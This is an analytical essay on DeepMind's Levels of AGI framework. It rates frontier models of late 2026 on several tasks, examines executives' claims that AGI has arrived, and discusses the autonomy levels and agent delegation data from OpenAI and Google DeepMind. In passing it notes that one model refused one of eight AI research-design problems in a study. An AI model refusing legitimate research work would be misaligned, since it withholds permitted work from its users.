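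IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* rates some of these systems higher than Morris and colleagues do. It lists AlphaFold, Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo as systems that "ostensibly outperform all humans" at their tasks, which is nearly word for word the definition of Level 5. Morris and colleagues place only AlphaFold at that level. They put Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4 and Watson at Level 2.

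This comparison is informal. IBM built two of the four systems and wasn't trying to apply the framework, so trained raters with the same instructions would probably agree more often. Better test results would not remove all the disagreement, though. Deep Blue's victory is public knowledge, but people can differ over whether beating one champion in one match shows that a machine outperforms everyone. Raters would need to agree in advance on what record is enough, and to state which version of a system they are rating and at what task.

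Most of the doubtful placements are off by about one level, which matters little to readers who want only a rough overview of the field. Judgment is enough to separate SHRDLU from AlphaZero, but it is too imprecise for a law or contract that takes effect at a particular level. If a rule applied to Expert systems and above, for example, DALL-E 2's developer would have good grounds to challenge a rating based on what most people can draw.

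### Chatbots at two levels at once

The most consequential placement is that of the chatbots, because it was the paper's answer to the claim that AGI had already arrived. As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs. They were still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They would become Competent AGI once they reached that standard on a broader set of tasks. (The table also lists Gemini, which Google released after the paper first appeared.)

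Later testing fits this judgment. GPT-4, which powered the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, scored below 50% on eight of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Those scores can't be converted into levels, but they make it hard to argue that the model was Competent at most things.

Morris and colleagues list the best language models twice in the table, as general systems at the first level and as Competent narrow AI "for a subset of tasks". The two ratings are consistent, because one can rate a chatbot's essay writing on its own. But the second can mislead readers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly reports that Morris and colleagues considered current systems to be Competent narrow AI and not any level of genuine AGI.

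Morris and colleagues hoped that publishing a model's full mix of levels in its model card, a short document describing what the model is for and how well it works, would give users and policymakers a shared understanding of how uneven the models were. Someone who knows only that a chatbot is "Emerging" might not trust it with a short essay, which it could write well, while a user who has seen it write a good essay might trust its facts, which were much less reliable.

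More than two years later, Morris, Altman and colleagues wrote that nobody was yet measuring this unevenness. They proposed subtracting the human average from the model's score on each task and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the human scores. In their worked example, the human average on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students, was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On the first version of the ARC puzzles, the average was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

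If people's scores follow a bell curve, the results also convert into percentiles, and from there into levels. The levels in the last column treat the people who took each test as the skilled group:

| Model | Test | Score | Standard deviations from human average | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME | 13.20 | +1.99 | 98th | Expert |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC | 41% | −1.02 | 15th | Emerging |
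| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME | 14.25 | +2.29 | just under 99th | Expert |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC | 75% | +0.47 | 68th | Competent |

The older model was at two very different levels, much like the chatbots of 2023. Morris, Altman and colleagues summarize this unevenness in a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's results across tasks. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models, mainly because the newer one did much better on the puzzles. Some of that gain may not reflect better reasoning, since the ARC Prize Foundation found signs that Gemini 3 had trained on similar puzzles. The index also doesn't measure ability, since a model that did equally badly on every task would score zero.

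Morris, Altman and colleagues chose these two tests only to illustrate the method. Because the percentiles depend heavily on who took each test, the two aren't quite comparable. The AIME figures come from people who are good at mathematics, while the ARC figures come from a more ordinary sample. The mathematics test is also too short to identify a superhuman system, because a perfect 15 would be only 2.5 standard deviations above average, or roughly the 99.4th percentile.

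A developer publishing such a profile would still have to choose the tasks. Users can interpret practical skills such as coding and writing more easily than mental faculties such as memory, but there are far more practical skills to choose from. One European list that Morris, Altman and colleagues mention has about 14,000. They think ten to twenty categories suit a model card, because fewer could hide important weaknesses and more would be unwieldy. They also accept that the extra information might confuse people, and that a model's measured strengths may differ from what users experience, as happened with DALL-E 2.

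## Placing a frontier model of December 2026

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a level for any model newer than the chatbots of 2023. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Morris and colleagues still write that no public system has reached Competent AGI "at the time of writing". But the only general systems they discuss in detail are ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as of September 2023. They renamed Level 4 in that revision but did not update the assessment, so it is now three years old and does not establish DeepMind's view of today's models.

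To assign a level to the strongest public models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4), a rater therefore has to combine results from separate tests. Few of those tests used these exact models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were new in November 2026, and many of the best studies tested slightly older models. A newer version usually does at least as well as the one before, with one exception described below.

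### Physics and mathematics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (language models connected to tools such as web search and programming software) on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem, for example, requires agents to redo a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime in four dimensions, by adapting the equations and solving them numerically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, solved 49 problems with web access and 46 without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way.

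No group of people took the test, so Astra's score has no human percentile. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighboring specialties would need considerably longer. The grading also provides some indirect evidence, because on several problems Astra did better than a leading expert's first attempt. The researchers had initially marked those answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions.

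The level depends on who counts as skilled. If the reference group is theoretical physicists in general, Expert seems safe, because Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. If it is the few specialists in each topic, Competent is easier to defend than Expert, since those people can usually solve the problems too. Chandra and colleagues go further and write that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. (They ran each agent only once, and 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 89%.)

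The restriction to "concrete calculations" is important. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result by known methods. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and find a simpler one when the first proves too hard. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at both, but the group can't quantify this and acknowledges that other researchers may have had different experiences. A rater should therefore record a level for calculation and leave "theoretical physics" as a whole unrated.

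In mathematics, agents have solved problems that no one had solved before. Chandra and colleagues list several, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI released a solution in September 2026. Some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

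A system that solves an open problem has outperformed every human on it. This is weaker evidence that the system is Superhuman at research mathematics, because people hear about the successes and seldom about the failed attempts. A rater would want to fix a list of open problems in advance and compare the shares that the system and professional mathematicians solve in a given time. The rater would also have to check that the model that produced a proof is the one available to the public. Expert is a cautious rating given the record, but it is a judgment because nobody has measured the system's percentile.

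### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to rate, because people and machines answer the same questions and their answers can be checked against what happened. It is also the only area here with a result that converts directly into percentiles. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search finished 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, which puts it at about the 97th percentile. Among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, which is about the 40th percentile. The bot therefore rates as Expert if all entrants count as skilled forecasters, but as Emerging if only those 54 do.

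Later bots did better, and by September 2026 AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). They finished ahead of every human in that contest, so they outrank the humans whether the comparison is with all entrants or only regulars. However, a single contest involves a good deal of luck, and most professional forecasters may not have entered.

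Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared bots with professionals on questions from May to August. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals' lead was about 20 points. This compares teams, so it doesn't show how any one bot ranks against any one professional.

ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting), supports the same conclusion. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. In late 2025 superforecasters still led with 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, has since concluded that the leading models have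 probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

If only professionals and superforecasters count as skilled, a bot that ties with them is at about the 50th percentile, which is Competent. If everyone who forecasts regularly counts, the best bots are probably Expert. The second group fits the framework better, because Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the skill, and superforecasters are the best of those people.

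### Learning an unfamiliar game

Learning a new skill is the metacognitive task that matters most to a general rating. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar games, tests a small part of this ability. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

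Nobody has practiced a newly invented game, so the reference group of "skilled adults" can only mean adults in general here. But the scores are not percentiles and don't show how many people the model beat. They depend on how many moves it needs compared with people, so 70.3% could mean that it failed some games, or that it finished nearly all of them less efficiently than people did. A score of 100% makes Competent plausible, at least if the human standard is no lower than the median player. The standard-setup scores don't settle whether the model is Competent.

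A model's score with a better harness shows its potential, but the lower score is the safer guide for someone who will use the model without that harness.

The test also covers only learning within a session. *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas where AGI systems can't match real intelligence*, a Business Insider story, reports that Demis Hassabis named continual learning as one of the three, along with long-term planning and consistency. Developers typically freeze a model after training, so it does not keep learning from its work as a new employee would, and it may have to relearn a game it mastered the day before.

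### Research judgment

Researchers also need judgment about what to study and how, which they often call "taste". Three 2026 studies of taste reached quite different results, partly because each tested something different.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments. They gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same second model wrote the code in every run, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

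Claude Opus 5.5 reached equivalent scores with less than half the computing time, a ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For Fable 5.1, the predecessor of 5.2, the ratio was 1.68 on the seven problems it did not refuse, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the best expert.

This result is not a percentile, but it allows a rough estimate of one. There were about three experts per problem, and the best of three people picked at random from a group is, on average, at the group's 75th percentile. A system that beats the best of three is therefore probably Competent and might be Expert. The experts were not a random sample, and the model would probably do better against average AI researchers. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, which much research lacks.

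*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well models choose research ideas. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote using only literature available in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the models' proposals lower, above all on their chance of success. The models often found the same topics as the human researchers but seldom the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. However, many human ideas never lead to a paper, so a model's proposals could be worse than the published work and still match the median researcher's.

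The weakest result comes from *TASTE* (2026), in which Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

If 77% is what a typical expert achieves, these models are Emerging at judging proposals. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score from 40% to 60%, so a score below chance may be bad luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap from 77%. A stronger reason to doubt the rating is that the labels record experts' preferences. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, TASTE doesn't check how the proposed research turned out. A model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally be right, although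 nobody has shown that these models were.

### Which level the evidence supports

The table gives the most defensible level for each task, taking as skilled the people who would otherwise do the work.

| Task | System tested | Human comparison | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations in theoretical physics | GPT-6 Astra | specialists' own solutions | Competent or Expert |
| Research mathematics | various agents | problems nobody had solved | probably Expert |
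| Forecasting | the best bots | professionals, superforecasters and contest entrants | Competent or Expert |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 | moves that people need | Competent with the adapted setup, otherwise unclear |
| Designing AI experiments | Opus 5.5 | the best of about three experts | Competent, perhaps Expert |
| Judging research proposals | several, including GPT-6.2 Astra | agreement with experts | Emerging |

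Five of the six results are compatible with Competent, but six tasks fall far short of a benchmark. Researchers chose most of them because they are hard or important for science. None measures everyday work, or the social ability, spatial reasoning and artistic creativity that Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to include. Models have a good record on everyday written tasks, and *A Definition of AGI* already gave GPT-5 full marks for reading, writing and mathematics. Their record on reliability is worse, since the best models still averaged only 85.6% on the main measure of DeepMind's exam of simple questions.

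With so much unmeasured, the rules a rater adopts decide the level:

| Reading of the rules | Level for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the tasks, none compulsory | probably Competent | no single task |
| More than half, and the system must learn within a session | Competent only if the rater accepts the adapted setup or reads the standard scores generously | unfamiliar games |
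| More than half, and the system must keep what it learns over weeks | Emerging | continual learning |
| About 90% of tasks | Emerging until someone shows otherwise | reliability, lasting memory and judgment |
| Every task | Emerging | any failure, such as judging proposals |

The first reading is the most favorable to the models. They write, program, translate and calculate well enough that they probably at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Some of their results might reach the Expert level, but nobody has shown that they reach it on more than half of a broad list of tasks.

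At a pass mark near 90%, which is closer to what Morris and colleagues expect, the evidence does not support a Competent rating, partly because the model has real weaknesses and partly because nobody has done the tests. If a benchmark had ten equally weighted areas, a model could fail only one. Lasting memory and consistency on easy questions would make two failures if the benchmark counted them separately. The fair rating is Emerging (Level 1), with many results at higher levels. Morris and colleagues gave the same rating in 2023, and Level 1 is wide enough to include both the models of that time and today's far stronger ones.

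Gemini 4 is harder to place. Chandra and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34 of the 50 physics problems with web access. The Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so that score is weak evidence of how Gemini 4 would perform. Gemini 4 may well belong beside the other two models, but a rater should wait for results on the same tasks before placing it there.

### Who says AGI has arrived

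After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both declared that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, which is a fact about deployment and doesn't correspond to any level of performance. In September he cited what Astra could do, which is better evidence, but he gave no standard to compare it with.

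Brockman's claim is easier to place if he was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues put at Exceptional. That level requires a model to beat 99% of skilled adults at most tasks, and the evidence above doesn't come close to showing this. If the charter only means outperforming the typical worker, the claim is closer to Competent and much more plausible, at least for work done on a computer. Since Brockman presented it as a personal view, Competent on most tasks is probably the most charitable reading.

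Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, disagreed with both men. He called it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's own scale. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, covers the whole range of human thinking, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence is the level beyond full AGI.

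Minimal AGI is similar to Competent AGI, and Morris and colleagues place Legg's earlier definition at that level, but the two standards seem to have different requirements. Competent AGI compares a system with people who have specialist skills, which minimal AGI doesn't seem to require. Minimal AGI does seem to require nearly everything that ordinary people can do, including remembering last week's work and counting the objects in a picture. A model could therefore match the median professional at most specialist tasks, and so be Competent under a lenient pass mark, but fall short of minimal AGI because it fails at an easy task. Brockman and Legg could both be right about Astra because they use different standards.

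Full AGI is harder to assign to a level. It would have to match the best composers and theorists, which suggests a rating of at least Exceptional on a list of tasks with no gaps.

The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg directs with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, uses a stricter definition than Legg's minimal AGI. According to its launch essay, an AGI must match every mental ability of the human brain, which is a pass mark of 100% in the framework's terms. The directors write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon. They state that the institute's essays are not Google's official view, so the launch essay is not a substitute for a DeepMind rating.

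These speakers all have commercial interests. Huang sells the chips, Brockman's company sells the model, and Legg works for a competitor. This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to ask each for a test. For some years OpenAI's verdict on AGI also had legal consequences. According to Aguilera Briones, the company's agreement with Microsoft at first let OpenAI decide whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights lasted until AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones, which meant that much less money depended on a declaration of AGI when Brockman spoke in September.

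### An outside assessment of the framework

Aguilera Briones wanted to know which definitions of AGI could settle a claim like Brockman's. The June 2026 paper introduces a method called DAF-AGI, which scores a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test based on it;
- whether it requires breadth, using areas fixed in advance or tasks the system was not prepared for;
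- whether it specifies if a system must act on its own;
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with;
- whether its results stay comparable over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change it. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the scores, because a total would hide the disagreements between definitions.

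| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

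Levels of AGI gets only a partial score for testability because it describes what a benchmark should be like but doesn't supply one. It gets a high score for autonomy because it grades autonomy in a separate table, so raters know that autonomy doesn't affect the performance level. It gets a partial score for stability because it has no procedure for changing the levels or the benchmark. These scores seem fair.

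The high score for breadth is more doubtful. Morris and colleagues make generality a separate column, but they don't fix the areas in advance, and they leave open whether a system must pass tests of learning. "Partial" would have been easier to defend under the criterion's wording, and another rater might well have chosen it. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and calls the result a plausibility argument that still needs validation. Nobody has yet tested whether independent raters agree.

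The paper then applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could hold only under the first definition in the table, and only if one accepted the claimant's choice of tasks. It remains unsettled under the charter's definition without evidence that machines could replace workers broadly. *A Definition of AGI* rejects the claim because it requires the well-educated adult's whole range of abilities, including long-term memory. The systems also fall short of Chollet's standard, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles.

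For Levels of AGI, the reason was simply that DeepMind had placed the systems at Emerging. That is a weak basis for a verdict in 2026. Aguilera Briones limits every conclusion to sources from 2024 and 2025, but the placement dates from September 2023. Some of the other evidence is also out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the version of the puzzles used in that competition, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. The conditions differed, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but few people would now cite these puzzles as proof that AI can't handle new problems.

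The objection to the word "many" still holds despite the newer evidence, because someone claiming AGI can use the word to leave out the tasks a system fails. The models of December 2026 can do far more than earlier ones, but nobody can check a claim that AGI has arrived without a list of tasks and a pass mark.

### Two readings of "Emerging AGI"

The framework's name for a general system at Level 1 is "Emerging AGI", and readers disagree about whether that means a kind of AGI. A rater who places the model at Level 1 therefore still has to decide whether to call it AGI.

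When the paper came out, The Decoder took the "Emerging" rating to mean that ChatGPT already counts as AGI, under the headline *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*. Aguilera Briones takes the same rating to mean that AGI has not arrived. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute goes further and misreads the paper as placing current systems outside genuine AGI.

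"Emerging AGI" can mean an early form of AGI, as an emerging economy is already an economy, or something that is not quite AGI yet, as with an emerging consensus. The paper supports both readings. Morris and colleagues put "AGI" in the label and place at this level Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already exists, but they also write of a "path to AGI" and consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions. The ambiguity was useful for a framework meant to accommodate rival definitions, since people who disagreed about the word could still agree on the level, but it works badly in a headline, where most people see only the word.

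Morris and colleagues also use a plainer name, "Level 1 General AI", which doesn't imply that AGI will arrive. For Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, a rater could write "Level 1 General AI at a 90% pass mark, probably Level 2 at a bare majority" and attach the list of tasks.

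## Choosing how much autonomy to give a system

A performance level for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't determine how people should use the model. Suppose a hospital has a system that reads X-rays as well as a good radiologist. It could let the system write the reports, or have a radiologist read every X-ray and use the system only to look for missed fractures. The system is equally capable in both cases, but the radiologist's job is very different.

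Morris and colleagues describe autonomy in a second table, separate from capability. More capable systems can be used at more levels of autonomy, and designers and users choose among those levels, with safety as one consideration. OpenAI's charter instead makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, which it describes as "highly autonomous systems". Under the DeepMind framework, a company could build an AGI and never let it act alone, or let it do so only for some purposes.

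### The six levels

Each autonomy level is a way of dividing work between a person and an AI system. In the table, Morris and colleagues also predict the capability level that "unlocks" each autonomy level, making it possible or likely that people will successfully deploy and adopt it.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Examples | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor | no AI | no AI |
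| 1. AI as a Tool | the person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | checking grammar; translating a sign with a phone | Emerging narrow | Competent narrow |
| 2. AI as a Consultant | the AI does a substantial part, but only when a person asks | summarizing documents; generating code | Competent narrow | Expert narrow; Emerging general |
| 3. AI as a Collaborator | the two work as equals and agree on goals and tasks as they go | training with a chess program; chatting with an AI character for fun | Emerging general | Expert narrow; Competent general |
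| 4. AI as an Expert | the AI leads, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does parts of the work | advancing science, for instance by predicting how proteins fold | Exceptional narrow | Expert general |
| 5. AI as an Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | a personal assistant that acts on its own ("not yet unlocked") | none listed | Exceptional general; ASI |

Some of the examples fit their levels poorly. A scientist who uses AlphaFold chooses the protein and decides what to do with the prediction, so AlphaFold is hardly leading the work. It looks more like a Consultant, or even a Tool.

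Autonomy is hard to rate because the level depends on how large a task the rater has in mind. AlphaFold predicts a protein structure without help, which resembles Level 5, but when the task is to develop a drug, people lead and AlphaFold does one part. Similarly, a spam filter sorts thousands of messages without anyone's approval, but it is only a tool for the person who has to answer the mail.

The autonomy table lists no narrow system at Level 5. Many narrow programs already do small jobs unattended, so this makes sense only if the level is about broad work, such as managing someone's affairs. A rater should therefore name the task before giving an autonomy level.

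### Why a narrow system has to perform better

According to the table, an AI system is likely to succeed as a Consultant if it is an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one, even though Emerging is two levels below Expert.

Morris and colleagues explain this by the unevenness of general systems. A chatbot rated Emerging may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, such as translation, and people can consult it about those. A narrow system is rated only on the task it was built for, so a translation program rated Emerging translates badly.

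So the general system needs as much skill at the task as the narrow one, but its overall rating is a weaker guide to that skill. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot for a task should look up its level on that task and ignore its overall level. Breadth may also help a little. A chatbot that has summarized a lease can answer a question about the deposit, which a program that only writes summaries can't do.

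Morris and colleagues think autonomy Levels 3, 4 and 5 may work well only if the system has certain metacognitive and social abilities as well as skill at the task. These include knowing when to ask for help and understanding what its user knows and wants. A model could write code better than 90% of programmers and still be a bad collaborator because it never notices that it has misunderstood the request.

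This requirement is hard to reconcile with the table, which lists Expert narrow systems as likely to succeed at Level 3. A chess program doesn't model what its human partner finds confusing. Either playing against one is not really collaboration, or some collaborations need much less social ability than others.

### When a lower level is better

The table gives the autonomy that a system's abilities might support, and Morris and colleagues stress that people need not use all of it. They give four reasons for sometimes using no AI at all, and illustrate each with a future in which fully self-driving cars are common:

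- education, because a learner has to practice driving;
- enjoyment, because some people like to drive;
- assessment, because an examiner has to see what the candidate can do alone;
- safety, because sensors can fail, or stop working properly in extreme weather.

These reasons also apply to mental work. A student who has a model write an essay gets the essay but misses the practice, and a better model doesn't change that. Tasks in teaching and examinations are meant to help students learn or to show what they can do.

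Safety is a different kind of reason for limiting autonomy, since better technology could weaken it. It also depends on education, because people can take over in an emergency only if they have kept up the skill. A society that wants human drivers as a backup therefore has to let them drive in ordinary conditions too.

Morris and colleagues also expect people to use the same system at different levels of autonomy. A law firm might let a model file routine documents on its own, consult it about contracts, and not use it at all when training new lawyers.

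### Control and automation

The best-known scales for ranking automation come from Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues, who published the first in 1978. Morris and colleagues call these scales "computer-centric" because they rank systems by how much control the designer gives the computer. For example, a program that suggests an action and waits for approval ranks below one that acts first and reports afterwards.

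The DeepMind table describes the working relationship between a person and an AI system. A scale that counted only decisions might put a Consultant and a Collaborator at the same level, because both may leave every final decision to the person. But a Collaborator also helps set the goals, which changes the person's work considerably.

In 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the assumption that people lose control whenever machines do more. For example, a camera that sets focus and exposure automatically does more than a manual one, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can give it more attention. Morris and colleagues consider Shneiderman's view compatible with theirs.

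"Levels of AGI" only partly accommodates systems that combine high automation with high human control. Its autonomy levels form one ladder, from a person in full control to a fully autonomous system, with no separate place for that combination. A coding agent might, for example, work alone overnight on a copy of a company's software, recording every step, and nothing it writes would reach customers until a programmer approved it. The unattended work suggests Level 5, while the approval suggests Level 4 or lower. The most informative description would give the level as well as what the system may change, what people can see and what they can undo.

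### One model at four levels

Suppose a programmer at a public library wants to let members renew their books online. The programmer could use the same model for this in at least four ways.

At Level 2, the programmer plans the feature and writes most of the code, and the model works only when asked. For a difficult piece, such as calculating a new due date, the programmer asks the model for code, reads the 20 lines it returns and pastes them in.

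At Level 3, the programmer and the model plan the feature together. The programmer wants a renewal button, and the model suggests automatic renewal because many members might prefer it. They agree to try both, divide the work and review each other's code. The programmer now spends less time typing and more time discussing the work.

At Level 4, the model leads. It reads the existing software, draws up a plan, writes the code and runs the tests. It asks the programmer about anything it can't find in the code, such as whether someone with an unpaid fine may renew. The programmer answers, checking with the librarians when necessary, and comments on the finished version before it goes live.

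At Level 5, the library asks the model to keep online renewals working and lets it decide what that involves. The model reads members' complaints, finds faults and releases fixes. The programmer may hear nothing for weeks, but the model should ask before releasing a fix that would erase loan records.

The model has the same performance level in all four cases. The cases differ in the software around the model, the permissions it has and how much attention the programmer gives it. At Level 2 the model only needs to exchange text with one person, while at Level 5 it needs permission to change a live website.

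The chance of catching a mistake also depends on the level. Suppose the library allows renewals for two weeks, but the model's code counts 14 days on which the library is open, which makes the renewal too long. At Level 2 the programmer would probably notice while reading 20 lines. At Level 3 the mistake might come up in review. At Level 4 the programmer has hundreds of lines to look at and may check only that the button works. At Level 5 the first person to notice may be a member waiting for an overdue book.

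The programmer might use several levels in one afternoon, or change level without meaning to. A programmer who approves every change unread is nominally at Level 4 but close to Level 5. Users may also not know which level they are at. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response.

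### Testing the predictions on the agents of 2026

Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely with Exceptional AGI or ASI. The best public models of December 2026 are far below that, at Emerging or Competent depending on the pass mark, yet companies widely use what they call agents. If these are fully autonomous, as Agents are in the framework, the prediction was badly wrong.

Lassiter and Bent show that even the leading companies define "agent" differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. A system could meet either definition while a person supervises it closely, so products sold as agents may be at Level 3, 4 or 5.

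#### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

AI companies have measured how much of their own research they can delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

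The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They probably did not delegate many that they expected an agent to fail, so the rate for all tasks of that length would be lower. The trend is also hard to interpret, because researchers may delegate harder tasks as the agents improve. If so, the doubling since March understates the progress.

Delegating a task can save time even if the agent succeeds in fewer than half of its attempts, as long as checking its work is quick. Let *t* be the time a person needs to do the task, *c* the time needed to instruct the agent and check its work, and *p* the chance that the agent succeeds. If the person does the task after every failure, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*t*, which is less than *t* whenever *c* is less than *p* × *t*.

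If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, delegating the task saves time on average as long as instructing the agent and checking its work take less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. At a 25% chance, the limit is 45 minutes. This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that failed attempts do no harm. Agents can therefore be worth using long before they can safely be left alone, which helps explain why they spread earlier than the table might suggest.

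Another figure from OpenAI is easy to misread as a measure of results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that the company's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day that a human researcher worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the number is the agents' running time converted into eight-hour days. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends all night making a discovery. The figure shows that OpenAI uses its agents heavily, but not how much of their work succeeded or how closely people supervised it.

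#### Who steers the code at Google DeepMind

AI can write most of a lab's code and still depend on people. By September 2026, AI had completed 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of merge requests (requests to add finished work to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous. For the rest, people still had to set the direction, correct the AI over several rounds or rewrite central parts.

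A team could reach the first figure without going beyond Level 2. If a programmer asked a model for every function and checked each one, the model would write nearly all the code, but the programmer would still lead. The second figure is therefore more relevant to the autonomy level.

Even the 11.9% of requests classed as "fully autonomous" don't correspond to Level 5, and many probably belong at Level 4. Huxiu reports that the label meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Counting rounds is a rough measure, since one long message can specify a whole program, while three short ones might only say "continue". The count also leaves out whether a person chose the task and reviewed the result.

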